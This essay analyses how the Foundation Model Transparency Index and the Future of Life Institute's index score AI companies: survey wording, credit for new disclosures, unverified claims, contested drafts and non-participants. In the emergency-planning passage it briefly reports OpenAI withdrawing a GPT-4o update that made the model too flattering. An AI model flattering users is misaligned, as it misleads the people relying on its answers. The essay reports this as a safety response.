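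A yes-or-no question lets a company choose the more flattering answer when the truth is in between. FLI asked companies whether their whistleblowing policy was public. Anthropic chose "Public" and linked to its policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, but explained that its broader whistleblowing policy was internal. Meta chose "Non-public", although it summarises its policy in a public code of conduct. The two companies gave opposite answers even though both keep a general policy private and publish something related. Readers can see this only because FLI also asked for links and explanations.

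Letting companies tick several boxes doesn't solve the problem. FLI asked what testers may publish about tests they run before a model's release. OpenAI ticked five of the six standard options, including the most favourable one, that testers may publish without the company's approval once the model is out. But OpenAI explained that this option covers only tests run independently on the released model, and that testers need permission to publish about the pre-release tests FLI had asked about.

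A company's explanation can contradict the survey option it selected. FLI asked whether companies had released the same version of the model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had made further changes and described them all in the model's documentation. But in its explanation, it admitted that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out some minor changes. It justified its choice by citing a fuller report on the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. FLI's published table appears to print this explanation under OpenAI's name as well, though it can only be about Google's models. If the reviewers saw the same table, they may have held Google DeepMind's answer against OpenAI.

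Multiple-choice questions work better when the options describe specific facts. FLI asked for the longest period that an outside tester had continuous access to the model, with options ranging from under one week to over five. The two companies that answered both chose "more than two weeks", which leaves little room for favourable interpretation. It also helps to include an unflattering option, worded neutrally. FLI asked whether companies had tested versions of their model that they had specially trained for dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents. OpenAI answered that it had not done this for GPT-5.5 because people can use the model only through OpenAI's own platform, so it considered other tests more appropriate. A reviewer may disagree with that reasoning, but OpenAI stated clearly what it hadn't done.

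Detailed options can also penalise a company that writes its policy in general terms. FLI asked which forms of retaliation against whistleblowers a policy explicitly prohibits, listing dismissal, demotion, legal action and several others. One company objected that its policy prohibits all retaliation and that, legally, this already includes dismissal and demotion. The objection is fair, because a policy with a longer list isn't necessarily stronger, and a company could add every item on FLI's list without treating whistleblowers any better.

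Some options also combine several measures, of which a company may have taken only some. FLI's question on emergencies had five such boxes, including one for a formal response plan with a threshold for activating it, a named commander and staff on duty around the clock. One company ticked all five without linking to any documents. OpenAI ticked none, but described its procedures and gave the example of withdrawing an update to GPT-4o after finding that it made the model too flattering. OpenAI's answer gives reviewers more to investigate, even though the other company looks better prepared at a glance.

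Companies can use open questions to advertise as well as to explain themselves. When FLI asked about plans for keeping AGI under control, OpenAI linked to its approach to safety and some relevant research, then described a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, to health and to making society more resilient to AI. That money may do a lot of good, but curing diseases has nothing to do with controlling AGI. OpenAI used the final comments box to list policy proposals, research grants and its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws.

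The comments box still had some value because it let OpenAI respond to earlier criticism on topics FLI hadn't asked about. In December 2025, reviewers had urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among people who use its models. OpenAI's 2026 comments began with new tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests use simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies, because some problems appear only after a long exchange. A survey with only fixed options would have left no place for this response. A word limit on the comments would keep that benefit and leave less room for publicity.

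Numbers are easier to compare than descriptions, but companies tend to leave them out if they can. FLI asked for the names and aims of each company's technical safety teams and the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each. OpenAI named two leaders and eight areas of work. Anthropic and Meta named teams and linked to their pages. None of the three gave staff numbers, the only information requested that outsiders couldn't have found in public sources. Z.ai reported "10+" people in its safety centre. FLI would probably get more numbers if it asked about staffing in a separate question with ranges to choose from, because companies couldn't answer it with team names.

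The same thing happened with a question about whether companies had carried out their safety frameworks. Two companies chose "substantially implemented". FLI asked companies that chose this option to specify what was still missing and when they would finish it, but neither did. In the FMTI, a company would typically lose a point for an incomplete answer like this, whereas FLI's instructions let companies skip anything difficult or inconvenient.

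If graders ask for the exact text of a policy, a company can't as easily answer with a favourable summary. FLI asked whether companies had a formal policy that *requires* them to notify authorities if a model exceeds their limit for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind quoted the relevant paragraph of its safety framework, which includes the words "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". A company can aim to share information and still decide not to, so the paragraph doesn't contain the requirement FLI asked about. Few readers would have known to check for this if Google DeepMind had only answered yes.

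## Crediting information that was not public before

A company filling in a rater's form can disclose information it has not published before. For the 2024 FMTI, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the index's team gave it a point for disclosing the size of its data. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the published version of the company's report, lists the 2024 index itself as the only source for the figure.

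AI21 Labs became more transparent by releasing the figure, since anyone can now read it. But it released the figure because a rater asked, so the point it earned is weak evidence of how open the company is when nobody is grading it.

### Where the 21 extra points came from

The average FMTI score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Bommasani and colleagues labelled every piece of information that companies made public because of the 2024 edition, whether in their reports to the team or in their own documentation. They counted 233 such disclosures from 14 companies, an average of 16.6 per company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024), which announced the results, also reported this new information.

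Bommasani and colleagues put the gain from new disclosures at 14.2 points, so the average without them would have been about 43.7. Roughly two thirds of the rise in the average came from information that companies hadn't published before the team asked for it. About one in seven of the new disclosures earned no points.

The set of companies also changed, as Cohere and Inflection dropped out and six others joined. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average and reached about 58, so they must have started at about 39, compared with 37 for all ten companies in 2023. Losing the two dropouts therefore explains about two points of the rise. The newcomers made almost no difference because they averaged only a point less than the other eight.

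That leaves four or five points. Five of the eight returning companies were scored on a different model from the year before, and some of the newer models may have had better documentation. Companies may also have published more in the meantime, or pointed to public documents that the 2023 search had missed.

Comparing only the three companies scored on the same model both times is cleaner. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. Their average gain is also 19, but nearly all of it comes from AI21 Labs, so the average alone could give the false impression that companies in general had become more transparent.

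New disclosures varied just as much between companies. They accounted for about half the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha (a German developer) and Writer each scored. AI21 Labs scored 75 in 2024, so about 37 of its points came from information it had just released. OpenAI's answers changed on only one indicator.

The figure of 43.7 probably slightly underestimates what the public could already read. In 2024 the team gave a point only where a company claimed to satisfy an indicator. In 2023 the searchers had sometimes found a qualifying statement in a company's documents that the company itself didn't think qualified. A company that overlooked its own published material in 2024 therefore lost a point that a searcher might have found.

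### What the companies revealed

Labour was the largest category of new disclosures, mostly because some companies reported using no outside workers. Aleph Alpha gave more detail, saying that it employed all its data workers directly, that they worked in Germany and that German labour law protected them.

Computing was another large category of new disclosures. Six companies newly disclosed how much computation they had used for training, four how long training took, four how much energy it consumed, and two how much carbon it emitted. Companies earned 17% of the available points for computing in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Researchers and regulators can use the amount of computation as a starting point for estimating a model's cost and its effect on the environment.

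An example closer to safety is the 2025 edition's indicator on how companies prevent the theft of their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about carrying them out by the end of 2024. In the 2025 FMTI, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time because of the index. The two groups differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, disclosed enough to earn this point.

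Other new disclosures added less information. Amazon explained how its rules for customers fit together with its rules for the model's behaviour, and began by citing its own public user guide. OpenAI's one change concerned tools for detecting AI-generated content. It said it had withdrawn its detector because the tool wasn't accurate enough, and that its commitments covered only audio and visual content. This implied that OpenAI couldn't detect text written by GPT-4.

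A rater has to decide whether such clarifications count as new information. A reasonable test is whether a careful reader could have answered the question from the old documents alone. If so, the company has only saved the rater some work. If the documents could be read two ways and the company said which was right, it has disclosed new information.

Some answers earned no point but were still worth publishing. Aleph Alpha said it couldn't give outsiders access to its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use, so researchers who want that data now know not to wait for it. AI21 Labs' answer about who had created its data was less helpful. The company described internet users in general as wealthier, younger and more often male, which doesn't show whose writing it had collected.

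Companies also disclosed nothing on some topics, even when asked. No company earned a point for disclosing which industries or people its model affected, how people used it or where they lived. The share of points earned for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute companies' reluctance in this area to legal risk. A request from a rater seems to work best when a company has the information and risks little by releasing it.

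### More information or more effort

The 2024 scores can be read as showing that the team got companies to publish information the public would not otherwise have had. The 233 new disclosures support this reading, and many are specific enough to be useful. It is harder to show that grading also changed companies' behavior more generally.

Bommasani and colleagues compare their index with audits of face recognition systems, where there is better evidence of such a change. In 2017, researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later those three systems had improved considerably. The audit seems to be the reason, because systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the researchers hadn't tested before, had gaps as large as the first three had in 2017.

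In the 2024 FMTI, the six newcomers trailed the companies graded in 2023 by only a point. If those companies had become more open because of their 2023 scores, the gap should have been much larger. The new method, which let companies supply unpublished information, explains the result better than lessons from earlier grading. However, four of the six newcomers were scored on open models, whose developers tend to score higher, and this may have hidden some of the benefit of having been graded before.

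The other reading is that companies earned points for the work they put into the index. Wan and colleagues say of their own 2025 results that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in", and companies that wrote their own reports averaged about twice the score of those that didn't. Effort mattered most for questions about how companies built their models:

| Domain | Indicators | Indicators on which only companies that wrote their own report earned the point |
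|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 20 (59%) |
| Model | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| Downstream | 36 | 8 (22%) |

On a third of all indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned points. Some of these indicators cover information that few companies would publish without being asked, such as how they organise their staff.

In 2025 the FMTI team also showed companies how to answer by giving them an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. IBM, which scored 95, copied the format of the examples in almost every answer. This makes the answers easier to compare and doesn't mean IBM's information is poor. But a competitor with the same information could have scored lower if it had put less effort into matching the format.

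Companies that sell to businesses have reason to put some effort into earning a high score. In *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University transparency index*, AI21 Labs advertised its transparency score as the highest among commercial general-purpose language models. Some developers told the FMTI team that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

Whether effort distorts a score depends on what the company spends it on. Bommasani and colleagues found that some companies didn't have the information the team wanted, and that obtaining it would have been costly. Others had to get several departments to agree first. The public learns more from this work than from a company rewriting a vague answer until it just meets the threshold, though the rewriting may earn the same point.

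You can often tell whether a company has disclosed something useful or only worded an answer to earn points by asking whether the answer would help someone who had never heard of the index. IBM reported in 2025 that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run, and an economist could use those figures. Earlier editions had a looser capabilities indicator that gave a point even for "text generation", an answer that would help nobody choose a language model. Stricter questions, like those of 2025, are a better remedy than refusing to credit new disclosures, because they make it harder to earn points with wording alone.

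### Disclosures that companies don't repeat

AI21 Labs gained more points in 2024 than any other returning company. When it reported on a new flagship, Jamba 1.6, in 2025, it didn't repeat its figures for computation, electricity and carbon emissions. Instead of environmental figures, it wrote that its computing providers had sustainability and carbon offset programmes, and linked to pages by Google and Amazon.

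| What AI21 Labs disclosed | 2024 (Jurassic-2) | 2025 (Jamba 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Computation used for training | 6 × 10²³ operations | Nothing |
| Electricity used | 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours | Nothing |
| Hardware | 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips | About 1,500 processors, roughly 60% Nvidia and 40% Google |

The company didn't keep reporting the same facts for each new model, but it didn't withdraw anything it had already published. Its 2024 figures are still in its 2024 report and are as informative about Jurassic-2 as they ever were. The company was also still open about some things. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, it disclosed in 2025 that it used public data, licensed data, data generated by other models and data from its own products with users' permission. It earned 11 of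 the 12 points for how it acquired its data.

A new disclosure is therefore poor evidence of a lasting practice, though it is good evidence about the model it covers. If a customer chose AI21 Labs in 2024 because it reported its emissions, that customer could not infer from the score that the company would report them for its next model.

Information that companies publish without being asked can disappear too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how staff and automated systems detected misuse, and how the company could warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the system card for o3, which mentioned that the model could refuse to use its image tool for a suspicious request. Nobody has measured whether companies drop new disclosures faster than material they published on their own initiative. There is some reason to expect this, since a company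 that published a fact only for an index has less incentive to update it after the grading ends.

Where a company publishes the information may also matter. During the 2024 process, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and Stability AI substantially revised the card for its video model. Customers are more likely to read a model card than a transparency index, and more likely to notice if the next model doesn't have one. A rater could ask companies to add each new disclosure to their own documentation before awarding the point.

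### Claims that nobody has checked

Bommasani and colleagues say that the researchers who run the index can verify public disclosures, whereas the Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues are correct if "verify" means checking that a company made a statement, but the researchers generally can't check whether the statement is true.

This matters less for the FMTI, whose scorers would be right to count even a false figure as a disclosure. But if a company falsely told FLI that it monitored the models its staff use, reviewers could raise the company's grade for a safeguard that didn't exist.

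A published answer does allow some checks. In 2024, Writer reported training its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, for a total of 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would use about 1.8 million chip-hours, about twice the reported total. The chips may have been idle half the time, or Writer may have made a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues print both numbers without comment. A rater could find discrepancies like this with simple arithmetic and ask the company about them before publishing.

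Outsiders have no obvious way to check some other answers, such as what a company paid its data workers or how IBM divided its $10 million. Wan and colleagues note that a model's cost is very difficult to estimate from outside, which is also why they value the disclosure so highly. Under a rule they introduced in 2025, a company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does. Usually it must also state that a contract forbids it to disclose the information. The rule is fair to a company that rents its computers, but it gives credit for another kind of claim that outsiders may be unable to check.

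The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 evidence on whistleblowing policies shows how a rater can treat a company's own account as transparency:

| Company | Evidence FLI listed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy public, plus answers to all 16 survey questions |
| xAI | Answers to all 16 survey questions |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Fragments public |
| DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No transparency |

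xAI had no public policy on the list, yet its 16 answers may have told readers more than the fragments available from Google DeepMind or Meta. FLI published the answers, so it was reasonable to count them as disclosure. But they were still xAI's description of a document that readers couldn't see. With OpenAI, a reader could compare the answers with the policy itself and find any exaggeration. FLI handled the difference well by naming the survey as the source of xAI's entry, so reviewers could give it less weight if they wished.

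xAI didn't answer the survey for the July 2026 edition. Readers could still consult its 2025 answers, but they had no newer ones to tell them whether the policy was the same.

Publication is a modest safeguard against false claims. If xAI had misdescribed its policy, its employees could have recognised the error and told a journalist. Competitors and customers can also challenge a published figure, but none of these people can challenge a confidential submission they haven't seen. A rater should therefore demand more proof for confidential evidence, such as the full text of a policy where it might accept a published summary.

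### Reporting three scores

The simplest way to deal with the ambiguity is to report the points from each kind of evidence separately. Suppose a rater scores two companies out of 100. Before the rater writes to them, Company A has published enough to earn 38 points and Company B enough to earn 45. Company A then earns 12 more points by supplying new information for publication and another five by showing the rater confidential documents, while Company B adds nothing.

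| Evidence counted | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public before the request (the *public-only score*) | 38 | 45 | B, by 7 |
| Also new disclosures | 50 | 45 | A, by 5 |
| Also confidential submissions | 55 | 45 | A, by 10 |

The order changes even though the rater applied the same standard throughout. Company B had voluntarily told the public more, but once the rater publishes the new disclosures, the public can read more about Company A. The rater has seen more evidence about Company A than anyone else has.

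If the rater printed only the 55, readers would not learn that Company A was the less open of the two until the rater contacted it, and they could not check five of the points. Printing only the 38 would give Company A no credit for publishing 12 points' worth of information, and so little reason to do so again. If the rater printed only the 50, readers would know what they can look up today but not how much of it depended on the request.

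The middle score is the best basis for a ranking, because readers can inspect everything behind it. The public-only score should appear next to it as a guide to what the company discloses unprompted. The third score shows how much the rater knows that readers don't, but it shouldn't affect the ranking. Otherwise a company could overtake a competitor with evidence that the competitor can't see or dispute.

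At present this third row would be empty for both indices. The FMTI team credits only public information, and FLI tells companies to leave confidential material out of the survey. The row could still be useful. Google told the FMTI team that publishing its computation figures could reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer its models, but it might be willing to show those figures to a rater in confidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already requires some disclosures that go only to regulators or to business customers, and suggest that assessing such limited disclosure could encourage more of it. A separate figure would let a rater assess it without presenting private assurances as public transparency.

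With its 2024 results, the FMTI team published a chart that divides each company's score into points for new disclosures and points for information that was already public. But the press and the companies mostly quote a single number, so a rater that wants readers to notice the difference has to put both figures in the main table.

A rater can calculate a public-only score without another full search. The rater can ask the company to link each answer to a page that was public before the request, and check the page's date against a web archive. Answers without such a link count as new. The score is a minimum, since a company may forget a page it published years ago, but companies have a reason to look if the score appears next to their name. The cutoff should be the date of the rater's first letter. Otherwise a company could publish a model card the week after the letter arrived and count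 it as something it had done unprompted.

FLI would need a different procedure because its reviewers give letter grades for whole domains. Its staff already highlight survey answers in the grading sheets, so they could first send reviewers the sheets without those answers, ask for a provisional grade, then add the answers and ask for a final one. This would take more of the reviewers' time, and some might be reluctant to change a grade they had given. But readers would learn how much the survey answers had changed each company's grade.

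Separate scores also discourage companies from gaming the rating by holding information back until the rater asks, then releasing it all at once to announce a large improvement. This doesn't raise a company's total score, because information published earlier earns the same points, but it can get the company named most improved in a headline. When the public-only score is in the same table, readers can see that the company had been withholding the information.

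Over several editions, the gap between the first two rows would also show whether companies start making new disclosures routinely. If Company A publishes the same facts about its next model without being asked, its public-only score should rise from 38 towards 50. If it waits for the next request, that score will stay near 38. If it stops answering altogether, as AI21 Labs did on emissions, the middle score will fall as well.

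## Letting companies contest draft scores

The FMTI team showed companies their draft scores in all three editions and let them object. Companies catch mistakes this way, because they know their own documents better than any scorer. But they have little reason to report a point they didn't deserve, so nearly all their corrections raise their scores.

### What companies could argue

In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues wrote to leaders at all ten companies. Each company received the definitions of the 100 indicators and its score on each one, with the source and a written justification for every score. Companies had two working weeks to reply, and the team promised to keep the correspondence private.

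The team's cutoff date for public information also applied to objections, so a company couldn't earn a point by sending an unpublished figure or putting up a new web page after seeing its draft scores. It had to argue that the team had overlooked or misjudged a document published before the cutoff.

Bommasani and colleagues dropped this restriction in 2024. The team returned the scored reports in April and spent several weeks discussing them with companies by email and video call. Companies could now support an objection with new information. Some objections still failed. Several companies asked the team to mark certain indicators "not applicable" because of their business model, but the team could only score an indicator yes or no. Companies also couldn't earn a point by arguing that an answer was obvious. For the indicator on who owned the hardware used to build the model, a company had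 to name the owner even if it thought everyone knew.

The rule about obvious answers makes sense because anyone who rescores the report should reach the same result without guessing. Refusing to accept "not applicable" is harder to defend, since a zero may then mean either that the company kept something secret or that the question didn't fit its business, and the total doesn't show which.

In 2025, all 13 companies had one week to send a first reply to their drafts, and many then exchanged long emails and met with the team. Anthropic and DeepSeek both responded, even though the team had written their reports for them. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's final report includes a statement that the information is proprietary. Anthropic probably supplied that statement during the response phase, since the team had drafted the rest. The statement earned no points, but it let readers see that Anthropic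 had chosen not to answer, which they couldn't have known if the team had only reported finding nothing.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Two working weeks | Several weeks | One week for a first reply, then further discussion |
| Could new information raise a score? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Companies that contested scores | 8 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Average rise | 1.25 points (the eight that contested) | Not reported | 9.71 points |
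| Scorers' initial agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The team decided every dispute itself, and none of the three papers describes an appeal to anyone else. In 2023 the team encouraged companies to publish a written response to their scores, so a company that lost a dispute could still make its case in public.

### How far scores moved

All ten companies replied in 2023, and all but Google and AI21 Labs contested scores. Those eight contested 70 scores in total, an average of 8.75 each, and gained ten points between them, so the team conceded about one objection in seven. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the objections often showed that a company had misunderstood an indicator or the team's reasoning. The team then improved the wording, which probably helped later companies more than the ten points helped these eight.

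Bommasani and colleagues don't report how many companies contested scores in 2024 or how much the scores changed as a result. New information added 14.2 points that year, but that figure covers the whole process, including the reports companies submitted before they saw any scores.

In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their answers on 18.9 indicators on average, with a median of 21. Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by 9.71 points on average, with a median of 9. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points to 66, so its draft score must have been 47. It would still have come third with that score, but only one point ahead of Anthropic instead of 20.

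The average gain of 9.71 points probably doesn't cover all 13 companies. Each company's score is a whole number, so the average gain for 13 companies could be 9.69 or 9.77, but not 9.71. A total gain of 68 points across seven companies gives an average that rounds to 9.71, and no other number of companies up to 13 can produce that figure. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, so they are the most likely group, although Wan and colleagues don't say so.

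If that is right, scores rose by an average of only about five points across all 13 companies, or somewhat more if Anthropic and DeepSeek also gained. It would also help explain why companies that wrote their own reports did so much better, with a final average of 54 points compared with 25 for the other six. Without the 68 points, the first group would have averaged about 44, so up to a third of the gap would have opened after the team finished its first round of scoring.

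### Why a score rises

One of the 2025 indicators asks for a company's policy on keeping and deleting user data. Anthropic missed this point because its policy left unclear how a deletion request affects the training data for current and future models. Suppose another company gets a zero for the same reason and objects. It could win the point in three ways:

- **Rater's error.** The policy explains this in a paragraph that the scorers overlooked.
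- **Clarification.** The policy promises to delete data "from our systems", and the company confirms that this includes training data.
- **New disclosure.** The policy doesn't mention training data, and the company describes its practice for the first time.

The score rises by one point in each case, but for different reasons. If the scorers overlooked a paragraph, the draft score was wrong and the public gets no new information. If the company describes its practice for the first time, the draft score was right and the company has since become more transparent. A clarification falls in between, depending on how ambiguous the original wording was.

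The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Wan and colleagues give only the total rise for 2025. They add that a few changes came instead from the team adjusting scores to apply the same standard to every company. The team's 2024 figures for new information combine what companies disclosed in their first reports with what they added after seeing their scores.

In the 2023 edition, new information couldn't count, so the average gain of 1.25 points came from errors and clarifications alone. If companies had found errors at the same rate in 2025, most of the 9.71 points would have come from new or fuller answers. This comparison is rough because the team had rewritten most of the indicators, and a company answering a stricter question for the first time could easily leave out a detail it was willing to give.

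The scorers' level of agreement also suggests that careless mistakes explain little of the rise. In 2025 the two scorers disagreed on only 138 of 1,300 decisions. If they made mistakes independently, each was wrong about 5.6% of the time, and both were wrong on only about four decisions. They may also have settled some of the 138 disagreements wrongly, but even settling them all by coin toss would have wrongly withheld only about 19 points from seven average companies, far fewer than 68.

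However, the two scorers belonged to the same team and may have misread indicators in the same way. If both read an indicator more strictly than its definition required, they would agree on a score that was repeatable but wrong. A company's objection can expose a shared misreading that a second scorer from the same team would miss.

### Errors that companies don't report

Suppose a company deserves 40 points. The raters wrongly withhold six of them and award four it doesn't deserve, so the draft score is 38. The company contests the six, wins them all and says nothing about the four.

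| | Deserved points awarded | Undeserved points awarded | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 34 | 4 | 38 | 2 too low |
| After the company responds | 40 | 4 | 44 | 4 too high |
| If the raters also remove the undeserved points | 40 | 0 | 40 | None |

The raters were right to accept each of the six objections, which reduced the number of wrong decisions from ten to four. Someone who looks up a single indicator is now more likely to find a correct score. But the total is less accurate than before, because the draft's mistakes had partly cancelled out.

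If a company wins back every point the raters wrongly withheld and keeps every point they wrongly awarded, its final score is too high by the number of wrongly awarded points. The final score is closer to the correct score than the draft was only if the raters wrongly withheld more than twice as many points as they wrongly awarded. For example, if a company deserves 40 points but the raters wrongly withhold ten and wrongly award four, its draft score is 34. Winning back the ten points raises the score to 44, which reduces the error from six points to four.

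Nobody has published how many undeserved points the FMTI drafts contained, but there is reason to expect some. Bommasani and colleagues say that in both 2023 and 2024 they usually rounded up when an answer deserved about half a point, and often awarded the point in unclear cases. They acknowledge that some scores may be higher than the documentation warrants. Leniency in unclear cases makes a draft less likely to withhold a deserved point and more likely to include an undeserved one, even if a lenient standard is arguably not an error when it applies to everyone. Objections from companies do the most harm to the total when drafts lean in this direction.

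The balance also depends on who gathered the evidence. Raters who search public sources miss some documents, so their drafts are more likely to withhold deserved points. A company that writes its own report has already had the chance to present everything in its favour, so more of the remaining mistakes may be points it didn't earn. A response phase should therefore improve accuracy most for companies that sent no report. In 2025 those companies also used it least, and Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek among them as having responded.

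Companies have some reason to correct mistakes that raised their scores. They check the final report before the team publishes it, and a company's lawyers may not want a false statement to appear under its name. But a company may also get a point it doesn't deserve for an answer that was true but too vague to satisfy the indicator, and then it has no false statement to correct.

Letting companies contest draft scores distorts comparisons between companies more than it distorts individual scores. If every company had the same mistakes in its draft and contested them equally well, all the scores would rise together and the ranking would stay the same. But suppose a second company also deserves 40, receives the same draft score of 38 and doesn't reply. The published table puts it six points behind the first company, even though both deserve the same score.

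### Correcting mistakes in both directions

The most direct remedy is to recheck the points awarded to companies, which they have no reason to contest. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues rechecked every score, source and justification after hearing from companies. They don't report whether any company lost a point. Scorers who review their own decisions may interpret the evidence the same way again. In the 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions could use scorers from outside the research team, mainly to make the results more reproducible. Those scorers would also be well placed to find undeserved points.

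The 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned 529 points in total. Having one new scorer review every point would add about a fifth to the original scoring work, in which two people each made 1,300 decisions. A rater that can't take on that much work could review a random sample of 100 points to estimate how many are undeserved. It shouldn't remove only the undeserved points it finds in the sample, because that would penalise companies whose points were picked by chance. If the sample contains many mistakes, the rater should review the rest.

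The rater should do this before it sends out the drafts. If a company contested six scores and then lost four other points, it might conclude that the rater was punishing it for objecting, and other companies might decide to keep quiet.

Another remedy is to apply each concession to every company. If one company persuades the rater that a general privacy policy satisfies an indicator, any competitor with a similar policy deserves the point too, even if it never asked. The FMTI team's adjustments for consistency in 2025 served this purpose, but Wan and colleagues mention them only in a footnote and don't say which companies gained or lost.

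Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), which grades large technology and telecoms companies on their privacy and freedom of expression policies, sends companies their preliminary results. Its staff decide whether the companies' replies justify a change, then compare the scores across companies once more before making them final. This comparison means that a company can benefit from a competitor's argument even if it didn't reply itself. It also makes a company that argues well less likely to be judged by a looser standard than the others.

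RDR's experience also suggests that a rater can exchange views with companies and still have some influence over them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Lauren Kogen examined RDR's 2018 index, which covered 26 companies. Kogen read RDR's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. She assessed the index as a whole, so her conclusion doesn't show how much the feedback stage contributed or whether that stage made the scores more accurate.

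Checking every company again takes time, but only some concessions require it. If the rater overlooked one company's document, or that company disclosed a new fact, the other companies' scores can stay. If the rater changed how it reads an indicator, it has to recheck every company it scored on that indicator. In 2025, each such change would have required up to 12 more decisions. The rater has to record the reason for each concession so that it knows which scores to revisit.

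It could publish that record as well. A useful entry would give the draft score, the final score, the cause of the change and a one-sentence reason:

| Indicator | Draft | Final | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | 0 | 1 | Rater's error | Section 4 of the policy already covered training data |
| Energy use | 0 | 1 | New disclosure | The company supplied a figure on 3 September |
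| Bug bounty | 1 | 0 | Recheck | The published terms don't say whether the model is in scope |

These entries are invented, but a real table for 2025 wouldn't have been much harder to produce. If the averages cover seven companies, those companies updated about 132 answers, and the team had already written a justification for every final score. With such a table, readers could separate corrections from new disclosures. They could also check whether the rater had conceded more to some companies than to others, since a rater that needs companies' help may feel pressure to accept their objections.

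Companies might be less frank if their exchanges with the rater will be published, since an early answer or a failed objection can be embarrassing. The rater can reduce this risk by keeping the emails private and publishing only the changes it accepts and the reasons for them. It should announce this policy before asking for objections. The FMTI team had promised companies that it would keep the 2023 exchanges private, so it couldn't have fairly published them afterward.

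A company's competitors, its former employees and independent researchers have more reason than the company does to report points it didn't earn. The FMTI team already publishes the evidence and its justification for each score, which gives them much of what they need. But mistakes found after publication are found too late to change the first headlines. A rater could instead publish its draft scores and invite objections from everyone before making them final.

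This is probably the most burdensome remedy. Journalists might report draft scores as final, and a company could lose customers over a mistake that the rater corrected a week later. Competitors could submit weak objections in bulk. Even companies' objections about their own documents failed about six times out of seven in 2023, and the team still had to review them. A less burdensome alternative is to accept challenges after publication, require each one to cite a public document, and issue all corrections together on a date announced in advance. Corrections would come too late for the first headlines but would make the lasting record more accurate.

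### Letter grades without a draft

Under FLI's July 2026 method, companies see no draft grades. This stops them from pushing their grades up by contesting only the unfavourable parts, but it also stops them from correcting mistakes before publication. For example, one survey explanation seems to be printed under the wrong company's name, which Google DeepMind or OpenAI would probably have noticed within minutes in a draft.

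Letter grades are also harder to contest than yes-or-no indicators. A company scored by FMTI can argue that its answer meets a written criterion, and the FMTI team can check whether it does. A company that received a C from FLI for Governance & Accountability could argue for a B, but it would be disputing the reviewers' judgement of the whole domain rather than a particular mistake.

FLI could let companies check the evidence without letting them negotiate the grades. It would send each company the facts in its grading sheets and ask for corrections supported by documents before passing the sheets to the reviewers. Companies would still be more likely to point out a policy the sheets had left out than one the sheets described too favourably. To balance this, FLI could ask someone outside the company, such as a researcher who has criticised it, to check the same facts.

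FLI's 2026 schedule left no time for such a check between collecting the evidence and grading it. If FLI gave companies one week, as the FMTI team did for first replies in 2025, it would have to close the survey a week earlier or grade slightly older evidence.

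## Scoring companies that do not take part

In 2025 the FMTI team asked 23 companies for reports and received seven. A rater can leave out companies that send no report, score them on public evidence, treat their silence as a failure to disclose, or make participation part of the score. The table applies each approach to the 13 companies the team scored, including six that had sent no report, Anthropic among them.

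| Treatment of companies that sent no report | Anthropic's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | None | 54 |
| Score them on public evidence | 46 | 41 |
| Give them zero | 0 | 29 |
| Score them on public evidence, and add an indicator for sending a report | 46 out of 101 | 41 out of 101 |

The team used the second treatment. The other rows are arithmetic on the same scores.

If a rater leaves out companies that do not take part, all its scores rest on the same kind of evidence, but a company can avoid a low score by declining. The FMTI team accepted this trade-off in 2024, when it scored only companies that had sent a report. Giving a zero stops companies from avoiding a low score this way, but it hides the differences between them. Anthropic and Midjourney would both get zero, although the team found enough evidence to give Anthropic 46 points and Midjourney 14.

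CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies on behalf of investors and large customers, gives its lowest grade, an F, to companies that don't answer its questionnaire when asked or that provide too little information to grade. All other companies that respond get grades from A down to D-, so readers who know the scale can tell a failure to disclose from a poor result. CDP explains that an F doesn't mean a company has failed at environmental stewardship.

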